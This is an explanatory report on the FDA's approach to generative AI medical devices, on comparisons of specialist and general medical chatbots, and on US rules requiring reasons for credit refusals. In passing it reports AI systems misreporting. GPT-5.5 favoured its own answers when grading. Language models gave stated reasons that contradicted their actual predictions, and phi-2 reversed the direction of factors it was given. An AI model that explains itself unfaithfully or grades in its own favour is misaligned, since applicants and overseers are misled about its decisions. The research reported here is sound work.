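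An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who handles the sampled cases well will probably handle similar ones well. That inference is much less safe for a general model, which weakens the analogy with doctors. Yang and colleagues found that a general model can excel at one medical task and do little better than guess at another. Rewording questions and prolonging conversations would expose some of this unevenness, but a benchmark can't reveal failures on kinds of cases nobody thought to include.

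Monitoring after sale is meant to catch what the tests miss. A company might regularly repeat the benchmarks, look for gradual changes in performance, and have independent clinicians check samples of real conversations. The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring.

The FDA would judge the finished product in its intended use, not approve a general model for medicine. It suggested that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give it a file of confidential information, such as where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail and how they will announce updates. Device makers could then refer to that file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The agency itself wondered why developers would take part, since they have little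 incentive to disclose anything.

### What the comments disputed

The FDA took comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals.

A central dispute is whether software can be competent in general or only at particular tasks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, rejected broad claims of "competency" in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants companies to name the clinical tasks a product should perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs a doctor, and to show where the product performs reliably and where it does not. Its request for tests tied to an intended use is notable because its members include developers of foundation models. That position would preserve the advantage of narrow products, which have fewer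 tasks to test. It also fits the evidence on general models' uneven abilities better than the comparison with doctors does.

The Chamber liked the idea of the grid but thought its boundaries were too vague. Two companies might place similar products differently, and small differences in wording might greatly affect costs. The Chamber asked for objective criteria and worked examples, and argued that the grid should not decide a device's legal class or its route to market.

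The FDA also suggested that software patients use without a doctor may carry more risk, because patients cannot check the output. The Chamber objected to any such presumption. It contrasted a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't answer the FDA's concern about the second kind of tool, which includes UpDoc's app.

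The proposal to exchange testing before sale for monitoring afterwards may be the hardest to settle. Innolitics considers it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one moment, costs money that a young company may not have and cannot predict every failure. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to such companies, but the argument has some force for models that suppliers keep updating. The exchange would also require more monitoring after sale, however. When the FDA earlier asked how to monitor medical AI in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements, Healthcare Dive reported. If companies secured less testing and also avoided new monitoring requirements, there would be less evidence before sale and little more afterwards.

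Groups representing hospitals and doctors also asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Formal rules could be a long way off. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency published its discussion paper on medical AI in general in 2019, and that the key guidance took years to follow. Meanwhile, the FDA set policy through individual decisions, and it accepted the first change control plans before it had guidance on them. UpDoc's clearance could become a similar precedent. Other companies can copy its design, in which a language model handles the conversation and fixed rules determine the decision.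 The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to a few generative tools, including an Aidoc feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports.

### Ways around device review

The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies choose functions that don't count as medical devices and wait for somebody else to test the rules.

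Congress created one exit in 2016, when it excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
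- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Aidoc's software analyses images and UpDoc's app instructs patients, so neither could use the exemption, but a language model that answers doctors' questions from records and guidelines might qualify. This helps explain why narrow products dominate the FDA's list in radiology while general models enter medicine through text. The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet because, although citations let a doctor check whether an answer is sound, the model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption and now tolerates some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

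The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. Covington criticised the agency for not answering that question for generative AI.

The statute also excludes software for administrative support, and makers of note-taking tools that write up consultations generally treat them as administrative. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a note can affect treatment. In an account of the FDA's concerns about generative AI, the Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of software that summarises a consultation and inserts a diagnosis nobody discussed. The next doctor to read the record could act on that diagnosis.

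General chatbots need no exemption because the FDA regulates products by their intended use, and a company that sells a chatbot for everything has not declared a medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview. Still, nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health, and a researcher told an FDA advisory committee that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. But according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health.

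UpDoc declared one purpose for its software and had to submit it for review, limit its doses and get permission for changes. A patient can ask the same insulin question of a general chatbot whose developer did none of this for the FDA. Regulating by intended use makes a narrow product easier to approve, but it also gives companies a reason not to declare a medical purpose. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patient group Generation Patient, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

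The newest route is the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, in which the FDA lets companies offer certain products to patients before authorisation while they collect data on how well the products work. Limbic is taking part with its voice therapist. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondary report, names Cadence, Dexcom and SonderMind as the other companies entering the pilot. It also reports criticism that participants largely define their own safety limits. If so, patients would be using a product before anyone outside the company had agreed on what it must not do.

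The agency has been stricter with older kinds of AI. In April 2026 it refused to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale, partly because of the limitations of monitoring afterwards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, since the radiology petition sought a lasting exemption for whole categories of device, whereas the pilot covers selected companies that must report their results. But a company with conventional software for reading scans must prove its accuracy before selling it, while a company in the pilot can begin treating patients with a voice agent and supply the evidence later.

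## Specialist medical assistants compared with general models

US doctors ask OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). OpenEvidence is an assistant built for medicine that answers clinical questions in prose and cites its sources, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose. If specialisation improves answers, OpenEvidence should serve doctors better than the general models. Regulation has little influence on the competition between them, because tools that answer doctors' questions from text can usually stay outside medical device review. Two studies published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence gives better answers.

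### What a medical assistant adds

A company can turn a general language model into a medical assistant in two broad ways, both of which appear in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026). It can train the model further on medical papers, patient records or worked answers. Or it can leave the model unchanged and give it material to work from, most often by retrieval. When a doctor asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant extracts to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The company chooses the documents, so it can keep to journals and guidelines, and the answer can cite the extracts for the doctor to check. A company can also limit accounts to clinicians, who are better placed than patients to notice a bad answer.

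*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that it gives him better answers than general models, partly because it provides references and its layout suits clinicians. He also said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it made. A competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from the publisher of a long-established medical reference work.

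Both are domain products, and neither is a narrow model. In one week of June 2026, doctors asked OpenEvidence what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, whether fluconazole tablets are safe in pregnancy and what causes nausea in patients taking certain Parkinson's drugs. Questions like these come from 36 medical specialties and the answers are free text, so no maker could test them all. The citations help auditors, but it is harder for outsiders to see how changes are controlled. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence on 15 June, they could identify the version only by date, because the product had no version number.

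### What doctors use

More than 80% of physicians use AI tools of some kind in their practice, Spichak reports, and OpenEvidence estimates that 40% use its product. Neither figure shows how many doctors rely on a chatbot for clinical answers. Doctors who use general models are harder to count because they can open ChatGPT without registering as doctors. Many hospitals are also giving their doctors chatbots built on general models, which the suppliers advertise as compliant with US health privacy law.

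Some doctors use both specialist assistants and general models. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but asks a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. If many doctors divide their questions this way, the result of a comparison between the tools could depend on where its questions come from.

### The study that general models won

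Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. They compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

The first two tests used the public question sets MedQA, which consists of questions from US medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which consists of realistic conversations about health. A panel of three AI models assessed the answers. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. It also reports a wider gap on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence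 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

The journal's reviewers objected that general models may have learned the answers to public questions in training. In response, the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors from a panel of twelve graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. On these questions, the general models again outperformed the clinical tools. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI Overview in Google's search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

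OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which sell the products that did worse in the study, both criticized it. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because it had refused their request to use its software in their own medical AI. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers.

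In a published reply, also in *Nature Medicine*, Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argued that the study's limited benchmarks restrict what anyone can conclude. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites both the study and the reply. The objection applies strongly to the two public tests but less to the 100 physician queries, which Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who were not involved in the study, considered its most compelling part. Ghassemi thought that general models' fluent, conversational style would help them even on those queries. The researchers released only sample questions, so nobody else can check the full set.

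### The study that OpenEvidence won

Feng and colleagues work at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and other US institutions. None is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the doctors who answered. Feng alone analysed the results, using a plan fixed in advance and without knowing which system was which.

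The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users between 7 and 14 June 2026. For each one, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw answers from two of four systems, with the names hidden, and judged which was better on five criteria, including accuracy and the quality of the sources. 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

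The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, a difference of about 30 points. They rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. The table gives each system's win difference on accuracy against the other three combined.

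| Comparisons counted | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, citations hidden | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −9.3 |
| Doctors without an OpenEvidence account | +22.6 | −16.2 | −3.6 | −4.6 |
| Only where the system's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |
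| Only "much better" counts as a win | +9.6 | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, with its largest lead on source quality (+38.8). Doctors tended to favour longer answers, and OpenEvidence's were usually longer than GPT-5.5's, but it won even when its answer was shorter. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, though by a smaller margin than its users did. Many of its wins were modest, as the last row of the table shows.

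The study has other weaknesses. The company emailed 12,000 doctors and only 1.2% completed the survey, so the graders may have been unusual in ways the study could not detect. OpenEvidence has tuned its product for doctors, while Feng and colleagues gave the general models little instruction on how to answer them. A hospital that wrote careful instructions might get better answers from the general models. The study also left out follow-up questions, so it didn't test how well a system handles a longer discussion of a difficult case.

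### Why the studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of tool that performed better in that study. Feng and colleagues say the NYU team took its real questions from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and they suggest that doctors use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. Rodman's habits fit that explanation. If doctors use OpenEvidence for quick look-ups and ChatGPT for puzzles, each tool could be better at the kind of question it usually gets.

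That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench questions and got opposite results on them. GPT beat OpenEvidence by 25 points when AI models assessed the answers, but OpenEvidence did better when specialists compared answers side by side. The grading method therefore probably matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons, and GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. As a group, though, the AI graders generally agreed with the doctors on which system was best. Differences in model versions may also explain some of the reversal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was the same in both studies, and OpenEvidence could have improved between them.

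A later comparison offers weak evidence in favour of specialist systems. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at universities and hospitals in Shandong, China, tested ten systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. Two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 (0.563 out of 1) and OpenEvidence (0.449), scored highest, but the general model Kimi-K3 was just behind OpenEvidence at 0.446. All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 questions about guidelines correctly, but they differed more when they had to apply that knowledge. OpenEvidence ranked first at interpreting real laboratory reports but seventh on written cases that explicitly stated the clinical question. The scoring rewarded answers that named a supporting source, usually a Chinese one, and the researchers did not test the general models with retrieval.

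The Feng study seems the best guide to which tool a US doctor would prefer for a quick clinical question, because the graders were specialists and the questions came from practice. It doesn't show that OpenEvidence is better at medicine in general. Neither June study shows that patients do better, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim this for any of these systems.

### Medical training and the next general model

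Further training on medical text usually improves a model, but newer general models often catch up. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. It is a set of 30 medical tests on which researchers from the companies Sophont and Prime Intellect and the research group MedARC compared 61 models in May. Their main score is a win rate, which reflects how often a model does better than the others across the tests.

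Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general model, had a win rate of 0.461. MedGemma 27B, which Google made by training Gemma 3 further on medical data, reached 0.502. The same kind of training raised the smallest version's win rate from 0.321 to 0.378. These comparisons are informative because the models in each pair have the same base and size.

A specialist model can lose its lead when a newer general model is released. Baichuan-M2, a medical model that the Chinese company Baichuan built on the general model Qwen 2.5 32B, scored 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base. Some of that gain may have come from training in step-by-step reasoning, which the base model lacked. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size, then scored slightly higher, at 0.559, with no medical specialisation. On open-ended questions, however, Baichuan-M2 still clearly outperformed Qwen3, by 0.476 to 0.413.

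Baichuan can start again from the newer model, but an even newer one may be out by the time it finishes. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, found that most medical models performed worse than their general counterparts and attributed this partly to outdated base models. It also noted that developers had trained the medical models mainly on published papers, which differ from the patient records doctors work with.

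*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. The researchers, from Lehigh University, Imperial College London, Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital, add new cases every week so that models cannot have seen them all in training. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against points drawn from a real doctor's advice. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, higher than many general models, including Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%). The size of GPT-5.2's lead is uncertain because the grader came from the same developer and its scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54).

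*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* notes that the models it compared also differed in age, scale and overall ability, so a specialist model's loss to the largest general model doesn't show that medical training is useless. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the smallest MedGemma needed about 500 times less computation to run than the most demanding model in the comparison. MedGemma 27B also beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on the medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026). A clinic that has to keep patient data on its own computers might reasonably choose a smaller model even if it is less accurate.

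Products that rely on retrieval should be less exposed to this race, because their makers can pair a newer model with the same library. But the library alone may not help a strong model much. When Yan and colleagues gave models access to medical references for cases from January 2026, GPT-5.2's score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%. OpenEvidence's advantage in the Feng study therefore probably comes partly from choosing good sources and writing answers the way doctors want them. Developers of general models could copy much of that if they thought the market worth the effort.

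### General and specialist models together

A hospital can also combine the two kinds of model. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which does so for heart patients. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai and a hospital in Jiangsu province, tested it on 613 past cases. It had to predict whether a patient would need to go into hospital within 180 days, whether the reason would be heart failure, and how severe the episode would be.

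GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, coordinated the work and made the predictions. Two small specialist models supplied it with findings. One turned the measurements in a heart ultrasound report into a written diagnosis, and the other did the same from an image of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each also reported how confident it was. HetMedAgent then told GPT-4o how much weight to give each finding:

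weight ∝ confidence × (1 − disagreement with the other specialists)

With only two specialists, the disagreement term is the same for both, so only confidence affects their weights. The researchers concede that this confidence reflects a model's certainty about its wording, not whether the diagnosis is right. The system also estimated its overall uncertainty, and at the standard threshold it would have referred 114 of the 613 cases to a doctor.

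Without the specialists, GPT-4o had an average AUROC of 0.671 over the three predictions. Adding the ultrasound model raised it to 0.752, adding the ECG model instead raised it to 0.734, and adding both raised it to 0.798. The separate gains add up to 0.144, close to the joint gain of 0.127, so the specialists mostly contributed different information. Keeping both specialists but replacing GPT-4o with any of five other general models gave an average AUROC between 0.764 and 0.791, so the specialists made much more difference than the choice of general model.

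Wang and colleagues conclude that combining a general model with a specialist one works better than using either alone. The heart results best support the claim about general models, because they compare the combination with GPT-4o and with medical language models, the best of which averaged 0.732. In a separate test on 668 chest X-ray cases, the combination scored 0.820, compared with 0.783 for a model built specially for the task. Nearly all the heart cases came from one institution, and the general models in the experiment are now old. Newer ones read medical images far better, so they may gain less from a specialist model's help.

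In HetMedAgent, the narrow models provide evidence and the general model, GPT-4o, makes the prediction. This reverses the division of labour in UpDoc's insulin app, where fixed rules set the dose. An auditor could test the ultrasound and ECG models separately against known diagnoses, but would still have to test GPT-4o on all three predictions and repeat the tests whenever the hospital replaced it.

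## Credit refusals and the duty to give reasons

A US lender that turns down an applicant has to give specific reasons in a document called an adverse action notice, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements it. Lenders can still use quite opaque models and compute the reasons afterwards, but it is hard to make sure that those reasons are the right ones.

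### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. After a refusal, it must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". There is no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

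But the notice can be brief. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant moved too recently or explaining why that matters.

The bureau issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, in May 2022, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), the bureau observed that law-abiding firms had long used advanced methods and still explained their decisions. The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), bars lenders from simply choosing the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, the lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected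 income" as the reason. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal has little legal effect, because the circulars imposed no duties of their own and the statute, regulation and commentary they interpreted remain in force. But it removed lenders' clearest examples of how specific a reason has to be, and a sign to applicants that the bureau would act against vague reasons.

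### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard makes the duty fairly easy to meet. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 180 points, and an applicant scores 140. The table shows her points on each factor. All the figures are invented, including the averages behind the last two columns.

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed |
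|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (share of card limits in use) | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent late payment | 35 | 75 | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Age of credit file | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 | −2 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 50 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 140 | 265 | 125 | 75 | 42 |

The simplest method is to rank the factors by points lost. Card utilisation comes first, then the late payment, then the age of the credit file. Recent applications lowered her score by only 5 points, so it would be hard to justify calling them a principal reason.

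To identify its reasons for a refusal, a lender can follow the bureau's commentary and compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar, so a lender that ranks factors by points lost should check that its results meet this test.

The same two factors lead under every method for this applicant, but their order changes. Card utilisation most distinguishes her from applicants in general, but people who just passed also tend to have high balances, so her late payment is the main difference between her and them. The age of her credit file could be a third reason under two of the methods, but under the other she does slightly better on it than people who got loans. Even a fully interpretable model therefore doesn't produce a single true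 list of reasons, because the list depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### Reasons from boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, have no column of points to read off. The effect of one factor can depend on all the others. To get reasons from them, lenders can use Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. SHAP, one of the two explanation methods that Pratama and Tseng compared, estimates these values. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, give the basic equation, which in words is:

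model output = baseline + the sum of every factor's contribution

To find each factor's contribution, the software starts with a baseline applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values, recording how the prediction changes after each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a factor's contribution is the average change in the prediction when that factor is switched, taken over all possible orders.

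An invented model with two factors predicts a 4% risk of default for people with low card utilisation and no late payment, 10% for high utilisation alone, 8% for a late payment alone and 24% for both. The refused applicant has both. If we start from somebody with neither and add high utilisation first, the risk rises by 6 percentage points, and the late payment then adds 14. In the opposite order, the late payment adds 4 and utilisation adds 16. Averaged over the two orders, utilisation adds 11 points and the late payment adds 9, which together account for the whole rise from 4% to 24%. Utilisation is the first reason for the refusal because its average is larger.

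Now suppose the baseline is somebody who was only just approved, with equally high utilisation but no late payment. Utilisation then contributes nothing, and the late payment accounts for all 14 points of the difference. Utilisation was the main reason before and is now not a reason at all, although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

Real lenders average over a sample of baseline applicants. With a sample of only the two kinds of people just described, utilisation would come first only if more than seven-eighths of them had low utilisation. A data scientist might choose the sample for convenience, and the applicant would never know. The commentary offers some guidance. On a scorecard, the Shapley values are equal in size to the shortfalls in the table above, so the commentary's two methods correspond to a sample of all applicants and a sample of those who just passed. A lender that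 used either sample for its boosted trees would have a reasonable defence, and a stronger one than a lender that compared everybody with its best customers.

Overlapping factors cause a different problem. In Pratama and Tseng's most accurate model, which combined boosted trees with a neural network, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs. In their logistic regression, it was one of the leading factors. The rankings differed because the data also included a loan grade that reflected the applicant's credit history, so the complex model could rely on the grade. A notice that gave "loan grade" as the reason would describe the model accurately but would not help an applicant whose underlying problem was an old default.

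### Language models as explainers

A lender could have a language model make the decision and generate the reasons for it. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reasons match the model's own predictions. The study used loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model estimated a borrower's chance of repaying from 21 factors and labelled each factor as helping, hurting or making no difference. The researchers then computed Shapley values, which measure how much each factor contributed to a prediction, for the models' predictions on 250 loans.

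They published a detailed comparison for only two factors. On the loan's risk grade, what the models stated broadly matched what they did. On debt relative to income, all three stated that more debt hurts, but high debt appeared to raise Gemma's estimate of the chance of repayment. One contradiction in six comparisons is thin support for the paper's conclusion that such explanations "often fail" to match. The Shapley values were also rough, since 21 factors can come in about 51 quintillion orders and each estimate used four. Still, a lender that relied on Gemma could have told people that their debts counted against them when the opposite was true. (All three models were also less accurate than boosted trees.)

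Each estimate took about 440 runs of the language model per loan, which a lender could probably afford with a small model. So a lender could compute reasons for a language model's decisions instead of asking the model for them. But computing Shapley values requires a list of factors, and there is no such list when the model reads bank statements or a covering letter as free text.

A safer arrangement is to keep a conventional model for the decision and use a language model only to explain it. Geng and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on LendingClub data covering 39,239 loans and 24 factors. For 500 loans, they gave each language model the correct ranking of factors and asked it to return the ranking as a list. Of 3,000 lists, 2,999 were perfect. In the remaining list,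 Claude changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. That would be a false reason in a real notice, but a simple check against the list of permitted factor names would catch it.

The researchers also asked the language models to name the four most important factors without showing them the ranking. The language models saw the applicant's data and the predicted risk, but not how the scoring model worked. The table shows the average percentage of the true top four they named, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

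| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9 | 51.5 | 21.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4 | 41.5 | 23.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 20.4 |

Picking four of the 24 factors at random would score 16.7 on average, so some of the models did worse than chance. They were probably relying on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Newer language models are much more capable, but they would still have to guess what another model calculated unless somebody showed them the calculations or let them run that model.

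The copying test asked only for lists of names, so it didn't check whether a language model can write sentences about the factors without distorting them. Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters, failed to do this in the August 2026 audit by Pratama and Tseng. The applicant was a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The researchers gave phi-2 the four main factors and the direction of each, but its text reversed the direction of three. The text never mentioned the size of the loan, which was the biggest factor, with nearly three times the effect of the next. It also counted the applicant's age against them, though age was not among the four factors supplied.

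The researchers suspect that phi-2's general associations about lending overrode the evidence in the prompt. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but a lender could still run the three automatic checks the researchers propose, which confirm that every factor in the text was in the prompt, that each factor's direction matches the calculation, and that the biggest factor appears. If any check fails, the lender would send a standard template instead. The law only requires the notice to list the principal factors, so a template is enough to comply, and a language model can only make the notice more readable.

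Regulation B distinguishes statistically sound scoring systems, which a lender must validate on its own data, from "judgmental" systems, which include everything else. If a lender let an off-the-shelf chatbot decide credit applications, the chatbot would probably count as a judgmental system. The lender's reasons for a refusal would then have to relate to the factors actually reviewed in making the decision, and the chatbot's own account of what it reviewed would be poor evidence of that.

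### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For almost 50 years, Regulation B also recognised claims of disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, even if the lender intended no harm. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could reasonably meet as well.

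The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this liability from the regulation, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the "effects test" does not apply under the act. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the proposal, and adopted it unchanged. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

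The bureau's main argument is textual. The act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims, it has no wording about effects. The bureau also worried that the old rule discouraged innovation and led lenders to consider race when designing their policies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, arguing that "on the basis of" is compatible with disparate impact and that regulators of both parties had read the act that way for decades. The history does favour the critics, as the bureau itself quotes a 1976 Senate report that told courts to use the employment cases as a guide. It is less clear how much that history should count when the text doesn't mention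 effects.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers disparate impact, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so borrowers can still bring such a claim and ask a judge to reject the bureau's view. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in that case.

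The 2026 rule doesn't change the duty to give reasons, which is in a separate section of Regulation B, but that duty can't replace what the rule removed. Suppose a boosted-tree model gives lower scores to people who shop at certain stores, and most of those shoppers belong to one ethnic group. Every refusal notice could truthfully list the stores, and no recipient would see the pattern. The lender would find it only by comparing refusal rates between groups, which federal law now gives lenders less reason to do. The change therefore makes complex models somewhat cheaper to use, which helps narrow models as much as general ones.

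State law still limits the effect. NCLC says that California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination statutes, and that state law may allow disparate-impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. The federal Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, although the housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on such claims.

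Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many disparate-impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August. A nationwide lender would still be wise to compare its model's results between groups.

### Two European rulings

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, although the newer AI Act adds other duties. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has explained in two rulings what this means for credit.

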